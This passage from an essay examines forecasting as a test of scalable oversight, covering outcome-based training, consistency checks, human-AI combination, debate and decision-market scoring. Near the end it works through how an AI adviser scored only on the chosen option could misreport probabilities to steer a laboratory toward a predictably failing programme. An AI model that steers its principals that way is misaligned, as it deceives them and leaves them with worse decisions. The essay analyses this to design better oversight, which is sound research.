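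Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a thesis at the University of Oxford, measured how much chance outcomes harm training in a simulated setting where the true probabilities are known. Levy took school maths problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75 and trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, in three ways. In the first, the reward depended on how close the model came to the correct answer, which stood in for a true probability. In the second, the result of one weighted coin flip replaced the correct answer. If the correct answer was 60, the model was trained towards 100 with a 60% chance and towards 0 otherwise. In the third, the reward depended only on using the right format.

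The model trained on the correct answers got about 75% of problems right, and the one rewarded only for format got about 67.5%. With coin flips, the average after 512 examples was about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. That is only one standard deviation below the format-only result, which is weak evidence for Levy's conclusion that noisy outcomes were usually worse than no useful feedback. The gap between coin flips and true probabilities is much clearer, at about four standard deviations.

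Chance may not be the only cause of that gap. Levy's training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question, as Turtel and colleagues' procedure does. GRPO also divides the differences by the spread of the group's rewards, which distorts the incentives when outcomes are random. Suppose the model's four forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the true probability is 70%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The table shows the average reward for each forecast, relative to the group.

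| Forecast | Before dividing by the spread | After dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | −0.025 | +0.38 |

The correct forecast of 70% does best before the division, but the overconfident 90% does best after it. The four scores are close together when the event happens and far apart when it doesn't, so dividing by the spread shrinks the heavy penalty for overconfidence much more than the small reward for it. In a note added in October 2026, Levy cites later research showing that training without the division improves calibration. Levy regrets having kept it and says that doing so weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training.

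Levy also trained models on real questions that had already resolved, letting them read old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. Training towards the current prices of 512 busy Polymarket questions worked much better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's forecasts were closer to the market price than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model. These results don't cleanly compare training on outcomes with training on prices, because the models trained on prices got ready-made news summaries instead of searching Wikipedia.

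Market prices are a poor substitute for true probabilities if the aim is superhuman judgment. A model trained to match the price gets a lower reward whenever it disagrees with the market, even when the model is right. The price reflects only what traders already know, and one of the main attractions of forecasting questions is that they can be graded without relying on what people already know.

Models can still learn to forecast from noisy outcomes. Turtel and colleagues' model forecast much better after training on ten times as many examples as Levy's simulation used. Their model was also much larger and their method somewhat different, so scale and method may both have helped. Levy also thinks that models can probably learn from either outcomes or true probabilities, but that true probabilities would make training orders of magnitude faster. Researchers could approximate true probabilities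 by rerunning a simulated world many times.

### Noise in real decisions

Noise may make forecasting a more faithful test of supervision, because the decisions that need supervising are noisy too. The laboratory that picks one of three research programmes will see one result, and luck can make a good choice fail or a bad one succeed. Goel and colleagues note that the outcomes people want to predict in politics and business are also infrequent. Anyone supervising advice on them will rarely have even 50 comparable cases, let alone 785. An oversight method that works only when someone can settle each answer would do well in tests on proofs but fail on decisions like the laboratory's. Tests on forecasts would expose that weakness earlier.

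This works only if the experimenters see more than the supervisors do. A supervisor can judge a few dozen forecasts without learning any outcomes, as she would in practice, while the experimenters combine the results of many supervisors over a thousand or more questions to find out whether the method helps. Even if she saw the outcomes, she would learn much less from them than Bowman and colleagues' participants could learn from the correct answers they were shown, because one outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good.

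But forecasting questions and real decisions may be noisy for different reasons. Chance may largely decide a close election three months from now, in which case even an excellent adviser has little to offer. Whether a research programme rests on a sound idea may already be settled, and a good enough thinker could perhaps work it out today. Alexander similarly suggests that someone who really understood AI and economics might be able to predict almost perfectly whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. A supervisor trained on close elections could learn that she should usually give little weight to an AI's confident disagreement with her. Applying that lesson to the research programme would be dangerous, because the AI might know far more about it than she does.

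Experimenters can't measure how much of a question is chance, but they can favour kinds of questions on which forecasters keep improving with better evidence or models, since accuracy on those must still be some way below the limit set by chance. Even then, the supervisor can't wait for enough outcomes to learn whether to trust a particular forecast. She has to judge it from the number the system gives and its stated reasons.

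## What a supervisor can check in a forecast

A forecast gives the supervisor one number to accept or reject, while a research report, plan or computer program may have thousands of parts, any of which may contain an error. This difference matters because the main methods of scalable oversight work on individual parts.

In critique, a person or a second AI system looks for errors in a piece of work and points them out to the supervisor. If a critic claims that line 412 of a program divides by zero when a list is empty, the supervisor can check that line without understanding the rest. In debate, two AI systems each try to expose a false step in the other's argument, so the judge may only have to settle one narrow disagreement. In task splitting, separate helpers each judge a small part of the task.

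These methods are of little use when a system outputs only a number, such as "37%." A critic can object only that the number is too high or too low. Splitting the task doesn't fully solve this, because a forecast can be wrong even when every fact it relies on is right. Someone who knows that a union's president has threatened a total strike and that the talks are going well still has to decide how much weight to give each fact.

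In other ways, a single number is easier to supervise than a long report or a program. If a report's conclusion depends on 300 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If exactly one step is wrong and the supervisor has time to check 30 at random, she has only a 10% chance of finding it. A program can also contain harmful code unrelated to its purpose, and practice on forecasts won't teach supervisors to look for it because a bare probability can't contain anything similar.

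### What one outcome reveals about the reasoning

AI forecasters can usually give reasons as well as a number, and those reasons can be broken into parts. But the eventual outcome is very weak evidence about which part was wrong.

Suppose an AI forecasts whether a parliament will pass a bill this year. It estimates a 90% chance that the committee approves the bill, an 80% chance that a vote then takes place in time, and a 70% chance that the bill wins the vote. Multiplying these gives about 50%. If the second estimate should have been 50% because the calendar is full, the right forecast was about 32%.

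If the bill fails, the supervisor learns very little about whether the AI was right about the calendar. Failure had a 50% chance if the AI was right and a 68% chance if it was wrong about the calendar, which is only 1.4 times as likely. An error about the committee or the final vote would also have made failure more likely. A yes-or-no outcome provides at most one bit of information, and identifying one faulty step among 16 takes four bits.

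Errors can also cancel. If the true chances were 70%, 80% and 90% in that order, the product would still be 50%. Two of the three estimates would be 20 points off, but a supervisor could not detect this from the outcomes of whole bills, however many there were.

Scoring the steps separately would help. The committee's decision is itself a forecasting question, and over many bills a supervisor could see which kind of step the AI misjudges. This brings forecasting closer to splitting a task into parts, although the later steps resolve only for bills that pass the earlier ones.

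The supervisor can also read the AI's reasons before the outcome is known. The experts who reviewed Opus's forecasts did this, and they could tell which fact Opus had left out. But the reasons an AI writes down may not be what produced its probability. The supervisor can partly test this by changing a fact the AI cited and asking for a new forecast. For example, an AI might say a strike is unlikely mainly because talks are progressing. If it gives the same probability when told that the talks have collapsed, their progress was not its main reason.

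### Full distributions

Researchers can get more information from a forecast by asking for more than one number. Good Judgment criticizes ForecastBench for asking only yes-or-no questions. Most questions from Good Judgment's clients have several possible answers or a numerical answer, and the clients want a probability distribution and reasons.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that asking for a distribution can reverse the ranking of forecasters. They asked up to 29 models for five values of a future quantity, such as the number of measles cases in a state. The model should think the true number has a 10% chance of falling below the lowest value, a 25% chance of falling below the next, and 50%, 75% and 90% chances of falling below the other three, in ascending order.

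They scored these answers with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). To calculate it, take every possible threshold z, treat "will the number be at most z?" as a yes-or-no question, and add up the Brier scores:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the number will be at most z, and 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the actual number y was at most z and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. An ordinary yes-or-no question scores the forecast at only one threshold.

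The researchers needed questions whose answers no model could have seen, so they built a benchmark from FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which players build empires. AI players play a game, which the software freezes at some turn to write a report on the state of the world. A model reads the report and forecasts, for example, how much money the Romans will have many turns later. The benchmark also includes yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, such as whether the Romans will have more money than they do now.

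The table shows the correlation between forecasting accuracy and general ability, as measured by Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

| What the models forecast | Kind of answer | Correlation between ability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest horizon | Distribution | +0.67 |
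| Strategy game, longest horizon | Distribution | −0.42 |
| Strategy game | Yes or no | +0.45 |
| Simulated epidemics | Distribution | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with crashes | Distribution | +0.61 |
| US measles 1928–1962, 2 weeks ahead | Distribution | +0.64 |
| US measles 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | Distribution | −0.41 |
| US influenza, recent seasons | Distribution | +0.14 (not significant) |

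In one set of simulated series, infections grow exponentially until a public health intervention brings them down. In the other, a quantity grows linearly and then crashes. More capable models did worse only on the epidemics, so the reversal requires accelerating growth before the crash.

More capable models detect accelerating growth and extend it further, which raises the top of their forecast range while the bottom hardly moves. Suppose two models forecast measles cases with 90% values of 1,000 and 5,000 (invented numbers). The CRPS penalty for a 90% value is one tenth of the distance if it overshoots the outcome, or nine tenths if it falls short. If the outbreak ends at 300 cases, the penalties are 70 and 470. If it ends at 4,000, they are 2,700 and 100. The higher value scores better in a severe season, but most seasons aren't severe. A question about whether cases will exceed 200 would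 score both models equally if they gave it the same probability.

Merrill and colleagues wanted to rule out that distributions are simply harder to write down, so they derived yes-or-no forecasts from the distributions the models had already given in the strategy game. For the four quantities that often decline, such as money and territory, more capable models did better on these yes-or-no forecasts, with a correlation of +0.50. Scoring the same distributions with CRPS reversed the ranking.

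The finding has limits. The models mostly saw unlabeled numbers. Telling them that a series was COVID-19 cases in a particular country changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, although naming the country and period made no difference for hyperinflation. The researchers also chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because growth had broken down there, so those results can't show how often the failure would happen in practice. The measles data are better evidence because they cover every usable season before the vaccine. The strongest model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones may behave differently.

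The result means that a supervisor who chooses the abler of two systems by its record on yes-or-no questions might get worse warnings about hospital beds. She could also help by questioning a system's reasoning. When Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but then followed the trend and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high. A reader who knew little about Brazil could have asked why it dismissed the reform so quickly.

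### Open-ended answers and the choice of question

Even when a forecaster gives a distribution, someone else has framed the question. In an open-ended forecast, such as "How will the dispute end?" rather than "Will the union declare a strike by December?", the forecaster also has to think of the possible answers. A system might foresee a suspended strike and a signed agreement when its supervisor had considered only victory or defeat for the union. Advice on a research programme often depends on this kind of foresight.

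Open-ended forecasts are harder to score. If the system predicts that the union will settle for partial concessions, someone has to decide whether the agreement the union eventually signs counts as partial. That brings human judgment back into the scoring, but the judgment is easier because the grader knows what happened. Experimenters could reduce the problem by having graders compare two forecasts without knowing who wrote them. Graders would still reward some vagueness, since a prediction of "a compromise" fits many outcomes.

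Choosing the question is a further skill, and Good Judgment argues that no benchmark measures it. In the company's trials, AI systems wrote questions that had ambiguous resolution rules or relied on nonexistent data. The systems also missed the political context that would make the questions useful to decision-makers. However, Good Judgment sells the human alternative, and the questions that Bosse and colleagues' agents wrote suggest that AI systems can now write clear questions on a large scale.

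Writing useful questions is harder than writing clear ones. The supervisor with three research programmes could receive accurate answers to 50 clear questions about conference attendance and hiring, and be no closer to choosing a programme. She needs questions about the weakest assumption in each programme, and finding that assumption takes much of the judgment she hoped the AI would supply. Forecasters on a benchmark don't have to do this work, because the organisers choose the questions.

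### Consistency checks

A supervisor who can ask for several probabilities can check whether they are consistent, even if the model gives no reasoning. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* as a way to find errors in systems that are better than any available judge. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and the supervisor can see this without knowing how good the team is.

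*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* tests a system that is already superhuman, the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Turning or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. It changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 for 20% of the 200,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09% of them. In one position from a real game, the program recommended a move and put Black's winning chances at 68%, then put them at 0% after the move was played, a contradiction that an amateur could spot.

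Testing positions chosen to confuse the program found up to nine times as many failures as testing random positions. When the program was given eight times as much search, it still had between a seventh and a third as many failures as before. In a test of its forecasts, GPT-4 predicted that sporting records would get worse in later years, which is impossible.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of a contradiction by how much a trader could win for certain if the forecaster ran a betting market at its stated probabilities. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to r earns ln(r/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

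In their example, a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency. The trader moves both prices to 50%. Ignoring other parties, the trader loses ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 on the party that wins and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 on the party that loses, for a profit of 0.04 whoever wins.

For any event and its opposite, with stated probabilities p and q, the largest guaranteed profit is:

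V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This measure is zero when p and q add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but give 0.057 because ten points matter much more when one of the probabilities is close to zero.

Checking forecasts for consistency can reveal some errors much faster than waiting for outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. If each party's true chance is 50%, both forecasts are ten points too high. Confirming an error of that size from outcomes would take hundreds of questions, but the contradiction is visible from these two forecasts alone. Whatever the true chances are, the Brier score of these forecasts will be, on average, at least 0.01 worse than that of the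 true probabilities.

A forecaster can be consistent and wrong. If the true chances are 50% each, a forecaster who says 60% and 40% passes the check. So the researchers tested whether consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They compared versions of eight models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 generated from news articles. They built related questions from these and applied ten checks. For some of the checks, the table gives the correlation between the size of a forecaster's contradictions and its Brier score. A high positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

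| Check | Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Chance of A and B = chance of A × chance of B if A happens | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both events | Chance of A and B fits the separate chances of A and of B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Opposites | Chances of A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Same question, same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |
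| Error rate on MMLU, for comparison | – | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy best on the forecasting-site questions and nearly best on the news questions. To pass it, a forecaster has to understand how two events are related, whereas it can pass the check on opposites by subtracting its first answer from 100%. All ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than a model's error rate on MMLU exam questions did, so much of the correlation may just show that good models are both more consistent and more accurate.

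The comparison also included few forecasters, about 12 on the news questions, and several were versions of the same model. With 12 independent forecasters, a correlation below about 0.58 wouldn't be statistically significant. Only three of the ten checks had a correlation above that on the news questions.

Consistency could also stop being a useful sign of accuracy once developers train for it. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the checks for opposites and rewording without knowing anything about the questions. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o mini that asked itself related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. This made it more consistent on the checks they had adjusted for, but did not reliably make it more consistent on other checks or more accurate. They suggest having an adversary invent new checks that the forecaster is likely to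 fail.

A supervisor can check forecasts for consistency on the day she receives the advice, but she can't score them by outcome until the questions resolve, which may take years. Paleka and colleagues, for example, released 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028. However, a contradiction doesn't show her which forecast to change, and the AI may contradict itself only because its answers vary from run to run. She should average several runs before concluding that it has misunderstood something.

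### People working with AI forecasters

A supervisor can use consistency checks to look for errors in a forecast without making their own. Other experiments have combined people's forecasts with AI forecasts, but they mostly tested assistance rather than supervision.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a November 2023 experiment in which 991 people forecast six numbers, including the Dow Jones Transportation Average and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. Each person could chat with one of three AI assistants. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened). The control group had a much weaker model that refused to make forecasts.

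The instructions worked, since the poor assistant was further from the truth than the good one on all six questions when the researchers asked them directly. The poor assistant overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one. But the people using the poor assistant did surprisingly well. Errors in the table are on a common scale, and lower is better.

| Assistant | Average error, six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
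|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good forecasting assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately poor assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Over all six questions, the two forecasting assistants were about equally helpful, but one question, on the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had an outsized effect on this result. Without it, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers decided to analyze the results without this question after seeing the data, so the evidence that the good assistant helps more is weaker than the evidence that both help.

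People with biased advice still made better forecasts than the control group. This may be good news about supervision, if they ignored the assistant's wild numbers and used the rest of what it told them. But the control group was forecasting unfamiliar quantities with hardly any help, so even bad advice may have given people a rough idea of the right size. On the migrant question, where the poor assistant was most wrong, its users had an error of 0.68, about the same as the control group's 0.71. The good assistant's users had an error of 0.34.

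A supervision experiment would have to measure whether people improved on the assistant's own forecasts, because a person can beat the control group by copying a good assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues did not report this. The poor assistant was also a mild test, since it followed instructions to reason badly and did not try to make bad forecasts persuasive.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared people with stronger models and found that adding a person made the best model's forecasts worse. The forecasts covered 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Models and people read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which projects would raise the most. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons,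 and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera without technology.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers as a group | 0.19 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and best investor combined | 0.67 | not reported |

(Elsewhere the paper gives roughly 60% as the best person's share of pairs, but this does not change the order.)

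Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person's judgment only adds noise to the judgment of a better machine. However, they used a formula to combine two finished rankings. The investor never saw Gemini's ranking or its reasons, and so had no chance to correct a mistake. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that people and AI might do better by working together during the forecast. The sample is also small, and even the difference between Gemini and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, so a fall from 0.74 to 0.67 could easily be due to chance.

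Simple arithmetic shows why averaging can hurt. Suppose the AI's forecasts have a mean squared error of a² and the person's have a larger one of b², measured from the true probabilities, and their errors have a correlation of c and no systematic lean. The average of the two forecasts has an error of:

(a² + b² + 2cab)/4

Let a and b be the root-mean-square errors of the AI and the person, and c the correlation between their errors. Averaging the two forecasts equally gives a smaller squared error than the AI's alone only if b² + 2cab is less than 3a². If their errors are uncorrelated, adding the person helps as long as her squared error is less than three times the AI's. If the correlation is 0.5, her squared error has to be less than about 1.7 times the AI's. Equal averaging therefore stops helping when the person is too much less accurate than the AI, and it stops sooner when they tend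 to make the same mistakes.

A supervisor can also replace the AI's forecasts on selected questions instead of averaging hers with them. Suppose the AI's Brier score is 0.16 and hers is 0.20 (invented numbers). If she replaces all its forecasts with hers, the score gets worse by 0.04. But suppose she replaces only the 10% where she notices that the AI has missed an important fact, and on those questions she scores 0.15 and the AI scores 0.30. The combined score improves by 0.015, which is more than Opus's lead over Gemini on Bench to the Future 2. Her general forecasting ability matters much less here than her ability to recognise when the AI is wrong, which none of these experiments measured separately.

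Other evidence on combining people and AI is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews a large field experiment in retail, where automated forecasts were best for uncertain, short-term demand and human adjustments helped in stable, long-term settings. It also describes research by Fügener and colleagues, who found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate, presumably because everyone's errors became more alike. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect and did not find it consistently.

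How people use the AI may matter more than how good it is. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) gave 14 three-person teams access to one of four language models, while 12 teams worked without AI. It attributes the AI-assisted teams' accuracy to their members' abilities, not the models' benchmark scores. But each model had only three or four teams, which is too few to show that the choice of model doesn't matter. The study also had ten teams work with a "Socratic" model that withheld answers, an interesting design for oversight because it keeps people from copying the model's answers.

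### Debate about forecasts

I found no experiment in which a judge listened to a debate about a future event, gave a probability and was scored against the outcome, though one may exist. Recent debate experiments with people use questions whose answers the researchers already know.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers recruited judges so that about half started with the wrong general belief about the topic.

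Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which isn't a statistically significant change. The debate result is encouraging but only modestly better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. When researchers asked judges about a related claim afterwards, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this isn't real evidence that the benefit extends to related questions.

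AI judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall was not quite statistically significant. Forecasting experiments could cheaply use weak AI models as judges on thousands of questions, but the results might not carry over to people.

Debate would also work differently for forecasts. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, one debater defends a falsehood, and the judge can hope the other exposes it. If the right answer to a forecasting question is 70%, a debater arguing for "yes" and one arguing for "no" can both be honest. One can cite the union president's threat and the other the progress in the talks, and the judge has to weigh them. Researchers could instead have the debaters defend different probabilities, such as 70% and 40%. The debaters would then argue about base rates and how to weigh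 the evidence, which is closer to what supervisors of superhuman judgment would have to assess.

In the closest existing work, AI forecasters discuss questions with one another, without a weaker judge. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tests whether discussion improves forecasting as it does mathematics and logic. According to a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion makes groups of different models more accurate, but not groups of copies of one model. Giving each model different evidence also keeps them from just agreeing. Debates usually use two copies of the same model, so using different models or giving the debaters different evidence might produce more useful arguments about forecasts.

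Because single outcomes are noisy, an experiment on debate about forecasts would need far more judgments than the 100 or so in each of Carro and colleagues' five experiments. Experimenters could get more from each question by also recording whether the judge noticed a planted flaw, such as an important article that one debater had been told to leave out. Since they would already know about the flaw, they could score the judge's criticism of the reasoning without waiting for the outcome.

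## Conditional forecasts and advice on decisions

Advice on a decision usually has the form "if you do X, Y will follow", so comparing options requires a forecast for each. Suppose the AI gives the laboratory's first research programme a 30% chance of producing a working method within five years, the second 45% and the third 20%. The laboratory funds the second. After five years it can score the 45% forecast, though only against a single outcome. It can never score the other two, because nobody will have run those programmes. If the third really had a 70% chance, the AI gave bad advice, and the laboratory could not tell from the record.

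*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) states this limit formally. It proves that when a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, is applied only to the condition that occurs, honest forecasts are the unique best answer for every condition with some chance of occurring. For a condition with no chance of occurring, every forecast gets the same expected score. So if the laboratory would never have funded the third programme, scoring gives the AI no reason to be right about it.

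Conditions that are merely unlikely cause a practical version of the same problem. A benchmark needs about 200 resolved questions to show that a forecaster gives 60% to events that happen half the time. If each question depended on a condition with a 1.5% chance of being met, the benchmark would need about 13,000 questions for 200 to resolve.

### A pause that changes nothing

Even if its condition occurs and it scores well, a conditional forecast may be useless as advice. It is the probability of an outcome given that some other event happens, for whatever reason. A decision maker needs a causal forecast, which is the probability of the outcome if someone intervenes to bring the other event about. Ordinary scoring rewards the conditional forecast instead.

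In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the writer took the position of a policymaker deciding whether to back a US pause on training frontier AI models, and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause a disaster with more than $1 billion in damage. The model gave 62% if a pause became law before the end of 2026 and 8% if it didn't. Most people would conclude that a pause makes a disaster about eight times as likely.

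Opus's written reasons show that its forecast meant something else. It put the chance of a pause at 1.5% because the president and Congress opposed one. It reasoned that only a shock could change their minds within weeks, and that if such a shock occurred, a disaster would probably occur too. FutureSearch considers this a good conditional forecast and thinks the fault lies in the question.

A pause with no effect can produce this pattern. As an invented example, suppose a shock has a 2% chance of happening. A pause passes with probability 60% after a shock and 0.5% otherwise. A disaster happens with probability 80% after a shock and 7% otherwise, whether or not there is a pause.

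Chance of a pause = 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 1.69%

Chance that there was a shock, if a pause passes = 0.012 / 0.0169 = 71%

Chance of a disaster, if a pause passes = 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.07 = 59%

If no pause passes, the chance that there was a shock is 0.8%, and the chance of a disaster is about 8%. But a policymaker who could impose or block a pause would face an 8.5% risk of disaster either way (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.07).

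A pause that works can look harmful or useless for the same reason. In the table, the numbers for the shock stay the same and only the effect of the pause changes.

| Effect of a pause on the risk | Conditional forecast, pause | Conditional forecast, no pause | Causal forecast, pause | Causal forecast, no pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 8% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Halves it | 29% | 8% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
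| Cuts it by 87% | 8% | 8% | 1.1% | 8.5% |

In the last row, the two conditional forecasts are the same even though a pause would prevent most disasters. It would be a serious mistake to apply here the rule in FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to the company's software, that two nearly identical forecasts mean the condition does not bear on the outcome.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes would not reveal the error. Across many worlds in which the useless pause passed, a forecaster who said 59% would average a Brier score of 0.24, while one who gave the causal answer of 8.5% would average a worse 0.50. Consistency checks would not reveal it either, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chances of a pause and no pause, add up exactly to the overall risk of 8.5%.

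A supervisor who read Opus's reasons would notice this problem. Opus said that a shock would explain both the pause and the disaster, and even a supervisor who knows little about AI policy can see that this is no argument against a pause. She is most likely to be misled if she sees only the two numbers.

She could also ask the AI for separate forecasts with and without a shock, then combine them using the chance of a shock before anyone knows whether a pause will pass:

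Causal forecast = sum over states z of (chance of Y given X and z) × (chance of z)

In the example this gives 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.07 × 0.98 = 8.5%, the right answer. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that AI could do this with many more variables. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, too many to ask a person to assess but manageable for an AI. The method works only if the list of variables includes every important common cause. The list should also leave out consequences of the pause, since holding those fixed would hide part of the pause's effect. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something similar, but there is no known study of how well it works.

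### When the forecast decides what gets scored

The forecasts discussed so far don't influence what happens, but advice is meant to. If people act on a forecast, and it can be scored only for the option they take, the forecaster has a reason to care which option they choose.

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a design in which the decision maker opens one prediction market for each option. Traders forecast how each option would turn out, and the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast. The organisers cancel the markets for the other options.

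A trader can profit from lying in such a market. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she did not improve the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. She then expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast, but the company's chance of a profit is 1/3 instead of 2/5.

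A single adviser can have a similar incentive. Suppose an AI believes one research programme has a 60% chance of success and another has a 5% chance. The laboratory funds whichever gets the higher forecast and gives the AI the Brier score for that programme alone, where lower is better. If the AI is honest, the laboratory funds the first programme, and the AI expects a score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it forecasts 0% for the first and 5% for the second, the laboratory funds the second, and the AI expects a score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The AI expects a much better score when it steers the laboratory towards the programme that will almost certainly fail, because that programme's outcome is easier to predict.

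An AI could learn, without planning to, to steer people toward options with predictable outcomes. If developers trained it on the results of advice that people had followed, training would reinforce recommending those options, because they lead to good scores. Ordinary forecasting questions don't create this incentive, since a forecast about protests in Niger doesn't affect the protests. They are therefore safer to train on, but supervisors who practise on them get no experience with an adviser that has a reason to steer them.

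Better scoring rules alone can't solve the problem. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats the options alike) gives a single adviser the right incentives if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast.

### Choosing at random

One solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are, and to divide the AI's score by the chosen option's chance. If the laboratory picks an option with probability d and the AI's score for that option would be s, the AI gets s/d when the laboratory picks it. Each option therefore contributes d × (s/d) = s on average, so the AI's expected total is the same as if all its forecasts were scored against outcomes.

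Suppose the laboratory funds the programme with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest AI now expects a total penalty of 0.24 + 0.0475 ≈ 0.29. If it says 0% for the promising programme, it expects 0.60 + 0.0475 ≈ 0.65, so it no longer benefits from lying.

Random choice also removes the difference between conditional and causal forecasts. If lawmakers drew lots to decide whether to pause, a pause would no longer be a sign of a shock, and the right conditional forecast in the example would be 8.5% with or without a pause. Randomised medical trials rely on the same principle.

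The drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes take an option that looks worse. In the 90/10 case, the laboratory's chance of success falls from 60% to 54.5%. Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can strictly reward honest forecasts only if every option always has some chance of being chosen, so such a market can't avoid this loss.

Giving an option a smaller chance of being chosen raises the amount the decision maker could owe the forecasters, because the decision maker divides their scores by that chance. Chen and colleagues show how to find the smallest chance that a budget allows. Suppose the decision maker could owe up to $1,000 for any option before the division and has a budget of $20,000. Each option then needs a chance of at least 1,000/20,000 = 5%, so with three options the favourite can get at most 90%. A budget of $100,000 would allow 98%. An AI in training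 receives a reward instead of money, and small chances make that reward noisier, because dividing by a 1% chance multiplies the effect of one lucky or unlucky outcome by 100.

People may also be unwilling to risk choosing the worse option. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who wants to hire the faster of two software developers but must be willing to risk hiring the slower one. They concede that this isn't credible, since managers prefer faster developers. A laboratory seems even less likely to spend five years on the worse programme to keep its adviser honest.

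Researchers have looked for cheaper arrangements:

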